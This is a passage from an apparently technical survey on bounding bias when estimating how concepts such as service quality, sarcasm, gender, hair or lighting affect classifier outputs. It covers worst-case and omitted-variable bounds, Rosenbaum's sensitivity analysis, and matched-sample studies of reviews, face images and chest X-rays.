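With other matches, multiplying L by the mean distance can overstate the largest possible bias. In the worked example, the good-service text describes better food in 35% of pairs and its match does in 15%. Food therefore differs in half of the pairs, and if it changes the output by at most 0.25, this method limits its contribution to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. But the same classifier scores every text, so if good food raises the output, it does so for the good-service text in the 35% and for the match in the 15%. These errors have opposite signs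 and partly cancel, so food can contribute at most 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.05.

Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, account for this cancelling. They use a computer search to find the average outputs that produce the largest bias while changing no faster than L allows.

### Intervals that allow for the bias

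Armstrong and Kolesár then widen the confidence interval to cover the worst-case bias. When that bias is at least 1.5 times the standard error, the 95% interval is approximately

estimate ± (worst-case bias + 1.645 × standard error)

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the bias can't be at its worst in both directions at once. For an estimate of 0.20 with a worst-case bias of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.014, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.37, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 for the ordinary interval. The wider interval excludes zero if L is below about 0.59, and an analyst can report that threshold for readers who doubt the choice of L = 0.5.

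These intervals don't require overlap. If some texts have no similar candidates, the worst-case bias stays large, so the interval stays wide however many texts the analyst adds elsewhere. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) describes another approach for such data that pools units with similar covariates, whether or not they received the treatment.

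Armstrong and Kolesár applied their method to the job-training data in which Abadie and Imbens had tested the regression correction. They set the limits from general knowledge about wages. For someone earning $10,000, for example, they assumed that a year of education could change expected earnings by at most 6%, and being married by at most 25%. They then multiplied all the limits by a common factor, which they varied. For factors of 0.2 or more, their best estimates of the effect of training lay between $940 and $1,150, compared with $1,794 in the randomized experiment. The possible bias was large enough to explain the whole gap.

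They also analysed the randomized groups. The method gave $1,623 ± $2,355, an interval that includes zero, while an ordinary comparison of the same people gave $1,794 ± $1,240. The worst-case calculation does not use the fact that training was assigned at random. It allows for every function within the limits, including ones that happen to favour the trainees, so it can miss an effect that a good experiment shows clearly.

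The regression correction may reduce the worst-case bias, because the remaining bias comes only from error in the fitted regression. If that error changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the limit on the bias for a mean distance of 0.3 falls from 0.15 to 0.03. But the analyst has to justify the 0.1. Armstrong and Kolesár point out that the correction relies on extra smoothness. If the analyst assumes only a limit on the slope and there are more than two continuous covariates, the usual confidence interval around a corrected estimate can miss the true effect too often.

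### Can anyone know L for a classifier?

Armstrong and Kolesár prove that any method that estimates L from the sample and uses that estimate to shorten the interval substantially must produce intervals that miss the true effect too often for some functions within the original limit. They recommend choosing L from knowledge of the subject rather than from the data, and reporting the results for several values.

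The analyst can run the classifier on any text, but this helps only partly, because L describes the average output on bad-service texts with given covariates, and that average depends on how diners write as well as on the classifier. To learn how the average changes within a gap between the candidates, someone has to write bad-service reviews that fall in the gap, and those reviews would be better matches than the ones whose bias the analyst is trying to limit.

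The analyst can set a limit for a single named covariate by editing texts. For food, this means changing the food from bad to good in a few hundred bad-service reviews and measuring how much the output changes. If the change averages 0.25 and rarely exceeds 0.35 in any kind of review, 0.35 is a reasonable limit. A separate limit for each covariate is easier to defend than one L for a distance that mixes food, length and tone.

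Calculating L from the classifier's architecture is less promising. When functions feed into one another, multiplying their individual limits gives a limit for the whole chain. If each of twelve layers can at most double a distance, the limit for all twelve is a factor of 4,096. Most texts stay far below this limit, but it has to allow for the worst case. The limit also applies to distances between the numbers that enter the first layer, which may have little to do with the covariates used for matching.

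A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bias cannot exceed 1 in size. At a mean distance of 0.3, any L above about 3.3 gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative. The range of the probabilities also limits the effect without any assumption about slopes. The good-service texts in the worked example have an average output of 0.715, and the average output on their counterfactuals must lie between 0 and 1, so the effect must lie between −0.285 and 0.715.

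The limit is loose for text because a tiny change in wording can have a large effect. Suppose "I'd come back for the food" and "I wouldn't come back for the food" are 0.05 apart in an embedding and their outputs are 0.7 and 0.2, so the slope between them is 10. If average outputs changed that fast anywhere, L would have to be at least 10 everywhere. With a few coarse labels as covariates, such jumps mostly disappear because each average covers many reviews. Replacing the labels with a detailed embedding reduces the unmeasured differences but increases both L and the distances between matched texts.

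### A style difference that nobody measured

Suppose the analyst has accounted for food and length, and the estimate is 0.20. Nobody recorded sarcasm, which might differ between the matched groups. In the earlier decomposition, an unmeasured property biases the estimate by its weight in the classifier times the difference in its frequency between the two groups. If sarcasm changes the output by at most 0.10 and its frequency differs by at most 0.30, the bias is at most 0.03 in either direction, so the effect lies between 0.17 and 0.23.

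| Influence on the output | Imbalance up to 0.10 | Imbalance up to 0.30 | Imbalance up to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Up to 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Up to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.40 |

Sarcasm could account for the whole effect only in the bottom right corner, where it affects the classifier's output twice as much as service does and is 50 percentage points more common in one group.

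Knowing the direction of the difference narrows the range. If sarcasm lowers the output and is more common among the bad-service matches, the estimate can only be too high, so the range is 0.17 to 0.20. Armstrong and Kolesár's formula also accounts for chance, which widens the range. With a standard error of 0.014 and no assumption about direction, it gives 0.15 to 0.25.

This calculation covers one property at a time. Ten unmeasured properties with the same limits could together contribute 0.30 if they all biased the estimate in the same direction. The calculation also leaves out the error from measured covariates. Adding the 0.15 from the earlier example to the 0.03 for sarcasm gives a range of 0.02 to 0.38.

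### Omitted-variable bounds

An omitted-variable bound treats all the unmeasured properties together. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a version for linear regression, and Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the approach to flexible machine-learning models. They compare a "short" analysis that uses only the measured covariates with a "long" one that would also include the omitted properties. The difference between the two estimates is exactly

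bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data provide σ and ν:

- σ² is the mean squared error of the short outcome regression, so it is large when the measured covariates predict the output poorly.
- ν² is the mean squared weight. For an average effect over all texts, a text's weight is 1 divided by the probability, given its covariates, of the concept value it has. It is large when the covariates nearly reveal the concept.

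The analyst has to make assumptions about the other three:

- C_Y² is the share of the short regression's error that the omitted properties would explain.
- C_D² is the relative increase in the mean squared weight if the weights took the omitted properties into account.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the regression and in the weights. If the two errors are unrelated, there is no bias, however large they are.

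The sarcasm example fits this formula. Suppose half of the texts report good service, there are no measured covariates, and σ is 0.10. Sarcasm lowers the output by 0.10 and occurs in 35% of good-service texts and 65% of bad-service texts. Every text has a short weight of 2, so ν is 2. Sarcasm explains 23% of the remaining variation in the output, so C_Y is 0.48. Including it would raise the mean squared weight by 10%, so C_D is 0.31. Here ρ is 1 in absolute value, so the bias is 0.48 × 0.31 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.03. This equals the effect of sarcasm times the difference in its frequency between the two groups, 0.10 × 0.30.

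The formula applies to doubly robust estimates, including regression-corrected matching if the number of matches grows suitably with the sample size. It is only a rough guide for a plain matching estimate with one match per text.

### Applying the bound to text

Lin and colleagues, who defined the isolated effect, adapted this bound to language in their 2025 paper. They call σ² the fidelity measure and ν² the overlap measure, and smaller values are better for both. They set ρ to its worst value, so the isolated effect lies within

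estimate ± σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

The robustness value, |estimate / (σν)|, is how large C_Y × C_D would have to be for the range to include zero. If the estimate is 0.20, σ is 0.10 and ν is 2, the robustness value is 1. In the sarcasm example, C_Y × C_D is 0.15, which is 15% of what it would have to be for sarcasm to explain the whole estimate.

Chernozhukov and colleagues define the robustness value differently. Theirs is the smallest percentage of both the remaining variation in the outcome and the variation in the long weights that the omitted properties would have to explain to change the conclusion. In the same example, it is 62%, ignoring chance. Anyone who reports a robustness value should therefore say which definition they used.

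A richer representation of the text usually improves fidelity but reduces overlap. It lets the regression predict the output better, which lowers σ. But it also reveals more about the target concept, which pushes some probabilities towards 0 or 1 and raises ν. The width of the range depends on the product of σ and ν, so adding information can widen it even if C_Y and C_D stay the same.

Lin and colleagues first tested this on Amazon reviews. They simulated each review's helpfulness votes from ten categories in LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as "home" or internet slang, so they knew each category's true effect. They estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. As they added categories, the estimates generally moved closer to the truth, σ² fell and ν² rose. The gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap in these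 tests, and the robustness value rose.

When they simulated the votes with a nonlinear formula, the result for internet slang was different. Its robustness value stayed about the same as they adjusted for up to six categories, then fell sharply as the estimate began to move away from the truth. ν² jumped when they added the last category. Adjusting for everything available was evidently not the best choice here.

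Lin and colleagues' second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial provided the true difference between the drugs. They represented the rest of each post in eleven ways, including simple word categories, embeddings and a list of health facts extracted by a language model. Every 95% interval included both the true effect and zero, so these posts alone were not enough to conclude that one drug worked better.

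The overlap measure was far worse for the MPNet embedding than for any other representation. BERT and RoBERTa embeddings have just as many coordinates but had much better overlap, so overlap doesn't depend only on the number of coordinates. Lin and colleagues also reduced the MPNet and RoBERTa embeddings to 200 dimensions with singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. After the reduction, both estimates moved from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. This is encouraging for an analyst with a large embedding, but it comes from one dataset with very noisy estimates.

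Some estimates of ν² in this test were negative, including the one for the reduced RoBERTa embedding. ν² is a mean square and can't be negative, so these values must come from noise or from poor estimates of the weights. A robustness value computed from one of them has no clear meaning.

The robustness value is also a poor guide for choosing between representations. It rises with the estimate, so if two representations have the same σ and ν, but one removes less confounding and gives an estimate of 0.30 instead of 0.20, the worse representation has the higher value. A high value means only that it would take a lot of bias to change the sign of the estimate, and the actual bias may still be large.

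### When the outcome is a classifier's output

Lin and colleagues studied simulated votes and people's weight loss, not the effect of a concept on a classifier. The algebra still holds for a classifier, but the quantities mean something different.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes information outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, from information that is in the text but missing from its numerical representation. Only the second kind can directly affect a classifier whose only input is the text.

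For the same reason, C_Y can't be small if "omitted properties" means everything else in the text. When people rate reviews, part of σ² comes from differences between the raters, which no property of the text would explain. A fixed classifier has no such variation, so the full text would explain all of the short regression's error and C_Y would be 1.

But with the full text there is no overlap, so C_D would be infinite, and it could be very large even after removing the sentences about service. If the analyst sets C_Y to 1, assumes the worst ρ and uses a very large C_D, the range is too wide to be useful. The true ρ is probably small, because most of the wording that affects the output has little to do with service. It is more practical to set limits for properties that could plausibly differ between the groups, such as sarcasm, formality and complaints about the price.

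The analyst can measure the influence of each of these instead of guessing it. They can have 200 bad-service reviews rewritten sarcastically, run the classifier on both versions, and compare the outputs. If the average change is 0.06 and the rewrites changed nothing else, a limit of 0.10 is cautious. The imbalance is harder to measure because someone has to look for sarcasm in both groups, but reading 100 pairs gives a rough figure. The analyst still has to rely on judgement for properties that nobody has thought of.

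### Rosenbaum's analysis for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed an older method that limits only how strongly an unmeasured property is related to the treatment. Suppose two reviews have the same covariates, but one has good service and the other has bad. If no unmeasured property matters, either was equally likely to be the good-service review. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) allows the odds of good service to be up to Γ times as high for one review as for the other. With Γ = 3, the probability that a given review in the pair is the good-service one can be from 25% to 75%.

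The method then tests the hypothesis that service affects no text's output. In the worked example, the good-service text has the higher output in about 85 of 100 pairs, all except those in which the match describes better food. If the hypothesis is true and Γ is 3, the good-service text has at most a 75% chance of having the higher output in each pair. The probability of 85 or more such pairs is then at most about 0.01. This bound rises to 0.05 when Γ is about 3.5 and to 0.13 when Γ is 4. An analyst would report that the result holds for hidden differences up to about Γ = 3.5.

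The method works even when the output is deterministic, because it treats the outcomes as fixed and only which of two similar diners got good service as random. This makes sense for reviews of real restaurant visits, but less so for a concept that exists only in the wording, such as the use of adjectives, because the writer chose the adjectives together with the rest of the text.

A bigger problem is that Γ does not measure how much the hidden property influences the output. In the sarcasm example, the odds of good service are 35 to 65 for sarcastic texts and 65 to 35 for the others, which differ by a factor of 3.4. That is almost enough to overturn the test's result, even though sarcasm can change the estimate by only 0.03. In Rosenbaum's worst case, the hidden property also predicts which text in each pair has the higher output, but sarcasm predicts this only weakly.

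Chernozhukov and colleagues criticize limits of this kind because they apply to the most extreme case, while the bias depends only on averages. For example, a phrase that regular customers use only when the service was good makes Γ infinite, even if it occurs in one review in a thousand and so has a tiny effect on the average.

The hypothesis is also less interesting for a classifier than for a drug, because an analyst who can edit a text so that only the service changes can run the classifier on both versions. If the outputs differ, service affects at least one text. Rosenbaum's test is more useful when the analyst has only past outputs and can't rerun the classifier, as may happen in an audit of a commercial system.

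### Omitting a known concept on purpose

Analysts can set limits on the bias from unmeasured properties by leaving a measured property out of the correction and seeing how much the estimate changes. In the worked example, leaving food out of the regression correction raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.25. An unmeasured property as strong as food could therefore shift the estimate by about 0.05 in either direction, so the effect would lie between 0.15 and 0.25. If the analyst believes that no unmeasured property is more than half as strong as food, the range is 0.175 to 0.225.

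The analyst has to leave the concept out of both the matching and the regression. Otherwise the matched texts will still be alike in food, and omitting it from the regression will appear to cause little bias. A small shift can also mean that another covariate stood in for the missing one. In the version of the example where longer reviews had worse food, leaving out food changed nothing, but an unmeasured property might have no covariate to stand in for it.

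Lin and colleagues tried this with the weight-loss posts. For one representation, they left out the word categories for movement, science, exercise and healing, one at a time, and calculated C_Y and C_D from the loss of information. They also masked drug names, body weights, and words such as "gain" and "loss". Masking caused a much larger loss than omitting any single category, but the lower end of the range stayed above zero in every case. However, that range didn't account for chance, and the ordinary confidence interval for the same estimate already contained zero.

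Chernozhukov and colleagues did something similar in a study of whether access to a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, increases people's savings. They estimated an increase of $9,002. But firms that offer these plans might differ in other ways that affect savings, for example by adding their own contributions. An unmeasured property as strong as income, the most important covariate, could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. They argued that no characteristic of a firm is likely to matter more than income. This is a sensible judgment about jobs and savings, but the data can't show whether it is right.

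The choice of ρ also made a large difference. None of the measured covariates had a ρ above 0.5 in absolute value. In a scenario based on the largest plausible employer contributions, changing ρ from 1 to 0.5 raised the lower confidence limit from $2,497 to about $4,600.

An analyst of restaurant reviews must similarly judge whether an unlabelled concept such as sarcasm matters less than a labelled one such as food. That may be a reasonable assumption, because people usually label the most important concepts first. But they also label what is easy to label, and sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a whole review.

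Limits also don't transfer well from one dataset to another. Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of bound to train models that had to work on unfamiliar texts. The models did best when ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for rating the emotion in sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

Where human-edited texts exist, the analyst can compare the limit with the actual errors. For Lemberger and Saillenfest's matched estimates on CEBaB, a limit of 0.10 stars would have covered the errors for all four concepts when the concept changed from negative to positive, but for none of them when it changed from negative to unmentioned.

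## Matched images and correlated visual attributes

Photographs of faces differ in hair, makeup, age, pose, lighting and background, and these attributes tend to be correlated. In CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, the men are on average older and darker-skinned than the women, as Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona point out in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021). Comparing a classifier's outputs on these men and women therefore also compares people of different ages and skin colours. Most image collections have labels for only a few such attributes.

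Pixel difference is a poor guide to whether two images make a good match. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, making a whole photograph 20 levels brighter gives a mean squared difference of 400. Adding glasses that change 3% of the pixels by 100 levels gives only 300, although a classifier may respond much more to the glasses than to the brightness.

Some researchers match images in pairs, as with texts. Others balance groups by selecting or resampling images until both groups have, for example, the same age distribution. Most of these studies measure a model's errors, or how similar it rates two photographs, rather than how its output changes when a concept changes. Residual imbalance biases these comparisons in the same way it biases estimates of concept effects.

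### The bias before matching

Goyal and colleagues measured the bias of an unmatched comparison on images they could edit. In one experiment, they pasted an object such as a dog onto photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a classifier to tell the rooms apart. They could produce every image with and without the object, so they knew its true effect. They did the same with the colour of horizontal and vertical bars. For blond hair in a gender classifier, they approximated the true effect with StarGAN, a neural network that changes hair colour in photographs.

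| Images and concept | Share with the concept in the two classes | Reference effect | Unmatched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, red colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Faces, blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Faces, blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

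In the first row, if there are equally many horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars are horizontal but only 40% of the green ones are. A classifier that ignores colour and always recognises orientation therefore gives a difference of 0.20 between the two colours. Matching red horizontal bars to green horizontal bars would remove this difference. Matching is much harder in the second row because only one horizontal bar in a hundred is green.

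Goyal and colleagues trained a network to generate pairs of images that differ in one concept, because they doubted that anyone could list all the confounders in natural images. They did not test matching. For the pasted object, the estimates from these pairs were within about 0.06 of the true effect. A second version compared each original image with a generated one and did worse, estimating 0.345 where the true effect was 0.694. As with RATE's double rewriting, the generator's flaws can cancel only if it produced both images.

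### Matching photographs of women and men

Singh and colleagues matched real photographs to test whether face recognition works equally well for women and men. They used a GAN (generative adversarial network), which learns to produce realistic images from lists of numbers. For each photograph, they searched for the list that would make the GAN reproduce it, and they measured how similar two photographs were by the distance between their lists.

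This distance captured pose and background better than race. Among the ten nearest images, 36.5% showed a person of a different race. With an embedding from a face recognition model, that share fell to 8.2%, but the error in the background's average colour rose from 33.2 to 40.3. Using both distances gave intermediate values of 14.8% and 38.9.

The final set had 500 photographs of women and 500 of men. The gaps in race, age and smiling shrank considerably, although the matching used no labels for them. The gap in makeup remained, probably because the collection has very few men who wear it.

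Singh and colleagues tested three recognition models, and all three gave lower similarity scores to two photographs of the same woman than to two photographs of the same man. This gap grew after matching, so the confounders may have masked part of it. Makeup could explain some of the remaining gap. The matching may also have removed part of the gap, because Singh and colleagues chose the second photographs so that the woman and the man each differed from their own first photograph by about the same amount. If women's appearance varies more between photographs, that variation is one way gender affects recognition.

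They also tried propensity scores, predicting gender from the GAN's numbers with 97% accuracy on held-out images. They considered this accuracy a prerequisite for matching, but D'Amour and colleagues' argument implies that it is a sign of poor overlap. Only 605 photographs per group were matched. The predictor gave the women in these pairs about the same probability of being male as it gave their matches, so these women were probably unusual for the collection.

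### Hair and lighting

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, found that much of the gender gap disappeared when they balanced hair between women and men. They used police photographs with plain backgrounds and controlled lighting. After dropping photographs with baldness or facial hair, they paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph in which hair covered the most similar area. They kept a pair if the shared area was at least 80% of the total area covered by hair in either photograph. They used these pairs to balance the groups, then compared scores across the whole groups.

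The model is ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. The main measure, d′, is the standardized difference applied to the model's similarity scores instead of to a covariate. The table shows the gap between women and men for pairs of photographs of different people, where a high score can lead to a false match.

| Group | Photographs kept per gender | Original gap | Mean gap in random subsets (standard deviation) | Gap after balancing hair |
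|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 2,127 | 0.509 | 0.503 (0.019) | 0.129 |
| Caucasian | 684 | 0.246 | 0.235 (0.030) | 0.185 |

The random subsets show how much the gap varies just from having fewer photographs. The reduction for African Americans is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence of a reduction for Caucasians is much weaker, because the balanced gap is only 1.7 standard deviations below the random average. The gaps fell almost to zero for photographs of the same person, but Bhatta and colleagues warn that some of these results may be unreliable because very few such pairs remained.

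The hair labels may have created a new imbalance. In a check on 100 clean-shaven men from each group, the software correctly labelled 81 of the Caucasians but only 32 of the African Americans. Bhatta and colleagues mention shadows and skin pigmentation as possible causes. The African American men who remained may therefore have had better-lit photographs than those who dropped out. Balancing hair also leaves differences in the faces themselves. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) found that women's faces inherently differ less from one another than men's do.

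The results do not necessarily contradict those of Singh and colleagues. The more reliable finding on hair concerns photographs of different people, while Singh and colleagues compared photographs of the same person. Celebrities also probably wear more makeup than people in police photographs.

In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied lighting as a possible reason ArcFace-style scores for two photographs of the same woman tend to be lower for Caucasians than for African Americans. They matched each Caucasian woman's pair of photographs to an African American woman's pair with the same change in facial brightness. The gap in scores fell by 24.2% among the 10,000 matches with the smallest changes in brightness, and by 46.8% among the 1,000 with the smallest.

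The further reduction comes from dropping women whose two photographs had different lighting, much as a caliper changes which texts an estimate describes. It does not come from closer matching, because the change in brightness was already equal within every match. When Pangelinan and colleagues matched on the full distribution of brightness instead, the reduction was 32.7% with 4,000 matches and 30.6% with the closest 1,000, so tightening the match didn't help. Their largest reduction in a balanced set was 57.6%, from keeping only certain types of brightness distribution. More than 40% of the gap remained, and they had balanced only brightness.

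### Synthetic faces as a reference

Researchers can avoid searching for matches by generating faces that differ in one attribute. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, compared this approach with an earlier study that tested commercial gender classifiers on real photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. The earlier study found the most errors for dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so the effects of skin colour and hair length were hard to separate.

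Balakrishnan and colleagues used a GAN to generate 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on every attribute, including age, makeup and facial hair. The researchers removed images of children and ambiguous or unrealistic faces, leaving 5,335 images.

Two gender classifiers trained for the study made the most errors on dark-skinned women in the real photographs, as the commercial classifiers had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour made no consistent difference to the errors. In a logistic regression of the errors on all the rated attributes, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects.

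The advice to engineers therefore changes, because results on the real photographs suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while results on the synthetic ones suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. The synthetic results don't show that the commercial systems are unbiased, since Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test those systems on synthetic faces. The dark-skinned women in the real photographs also still face more errors, even if hair length is the reason.

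Unintended differences also remained between the synthetic faces. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may explain why long hair did not cause more errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned man look female. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. If earrings made the classifiers more likely to label a face as female, they would have reduced errors on dark-skinned women, which could have hidden an effect of skin colour.

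Extending the method to face recognition takes more human work because synthetic people have no recorded identity. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 555,000 human annotations for 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) similarly compared synthetic and real faces for CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

Newer image generators still don't provide perfect references. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradeoff between making the requested change and keeping the person's identity. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that switches concepts on and off while preserving the correlations between features. This may make the images more plausible, but if removing a beard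 also changes the hair, the result is not a reference for the beard's direct effect.

### Resampling chest X-rays

Medical researchers more often balance groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones et al., 2021) studied models that detect disease in chest X-rays from the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections. In both collections, Black patients were on average younger than White patients and had different rates of disease.

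Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the original ones, allowing the same scan to appear more than once. The new sets had equal numbers of scans from each racial group and controlled for age and disease prevalence. The table shows the false positive rate for Black patients, with each model's decision threshold set so that the rate across all patients was 0.20.

| Collection | Label | Original test set | Resampled test set |
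|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | No finding | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR | No finding | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pleural effusion | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A false positive for "no finding" is a patient with a finding whom the model labels as clear. Resampling removed most of this disparity. Changing only the share of patients with a finding would not have removed it, because the false positive rate is calculated only among those patients. The improvement therefore probably came from changes in age or in the mix of diseases.

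Even after resampling, the models behaved differently for Black patients on pleural effusion. In CheXpert, they detected 72% of Black patients' effusions and 78% of White patients'. The causes could include differences in severity or errors in the diagnoses used as labels. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling can't correct wrong labels. Their list of balanced properties also doesn't include sex, although women account for 60% of Black patients' scans in MIMIC-CXR and 43% of White patients'.

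The confidence intervals for the resampled sets look too narrow. The original CheXpert test set had 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients, and the model recognised 84% of them, with an interval from 80% to 88%. After resampling, the interval was 80% to 82%. That precision would require several thousand different scans, so the calculation probably counted copies of the same scan as separate scans.

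*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances MIMIC-CXR in a similar way and attributes the remaining differences to the model's behaviour. That conclusion is too strong if the labels are less accurate for some groups. Differences in prevalence still need attention. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports an enlarged heart in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients in its X-ray data.

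*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) instead splits patients by one risk factor at a time, using the ten factors that differ most between groups. If the performance gap persists in either half, the paper rules out that factor as a confounder. This rule can miss factors that jointly cause the gap. For example, if two unrelated factors each cause half of a four-point gap, splitting by either one still leaves a two-point gap, so the rule could dismiss both.

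### Regression, balance checks and bounds for images

None of these studies applies the Abadie–Imbens correction to matched images. It would work as it does for texts, with covariates such as age, head angle, brightness, makeup and the area covered by hair. For chest X-rays, the covariates could include age, sex, severity and the direction from which the scan was taken.

The makeup differences that remain in Singh and colleagues' pairs show why it matters whether the analyst estimates the effect of gender for the women's photographs or the men's. To estimate the effect for the women's photographs, the analyst fits the outcome regression to men's photographs. Hardly any of those men wear makeup, so the regression can't estimate how makeup affects the output. To estimate the effect for the men's photographs, the analyst fits the regression to women's photographs, which may include enough women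 without makeup for both matching and fitting the regression.

Correcting for an entire image embedding carries the same risk as correcting for an entire text embedding, because the embedding also contains information about the target concept. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, encountered this problem when estimating how skin tone affects the number of likes on Instagram. They used double machine learning, which predicts both the attribute and the outcome from the covariates and then relates the unpredicted part of one to that of the other.

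Their solution uses deepfakes that change a person's skin tone. The difference between the embeddings of the original and the altered photograph gives a direction for skin tone, and they subtract 95% of each embedding's component along it. They also train the embedding so that it reveals little about skin tone. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 73% to 97%. On 232,089 real posts, the estimated effect of darker skin changed from −1,455 likes to −522, with a p-value of 0.062.

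The result is encouraging, but it concerns likes, which are human responses rather than a classifier's outputs. Liu and colleagues also argue that the new embedding controls for confounding because it predicts likes better. The new embedding explained 63% of the variation in likes, while the standard one predicted them worse than a simple average. But they had trained the new embedding partly to predict likes, so its predictions could have improved even if it still contained information about skin tone.

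Balance checks also work for images if the analyst applies them to named attributes. Singh and colleagues compared single attributes and combinations such as age and race. Training a group predictor on whole faces fails for the same reason as training one on full texts. Goyal and colleagues ran a placebo test in which they assigned a made-up concept to images at random, and their generator correctly estimated an effect near zero (0.003). But a random concept can't reveal confounding, just as a random split of bad-service reviews can't.

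No image study appears to have calculated worst-case or omitted-variable bounds for matched photographs. A bound based on pixel distance would be useless, because changes too small for people to notice can greatly change a classifier's output. An analyst could more easily bound the bias from one attribute at a time, as with sarcasm in reviews. For earrings, the analyst would add them to a few hundred faces, measure the change in output, and count how often earrings occur in each group.

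*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) comes closest to such a bound, but it concerns image generators rather than matching. Its method produces several predictions that all fit the observed data under different assumptions about a hidden confounder. In one test, the predictions ranged from 0.385 to 0.506, and the correct value was 0.463. The range covers only the settings the researchers tried, so the correct value could fall outside it if the confounder were stronger.
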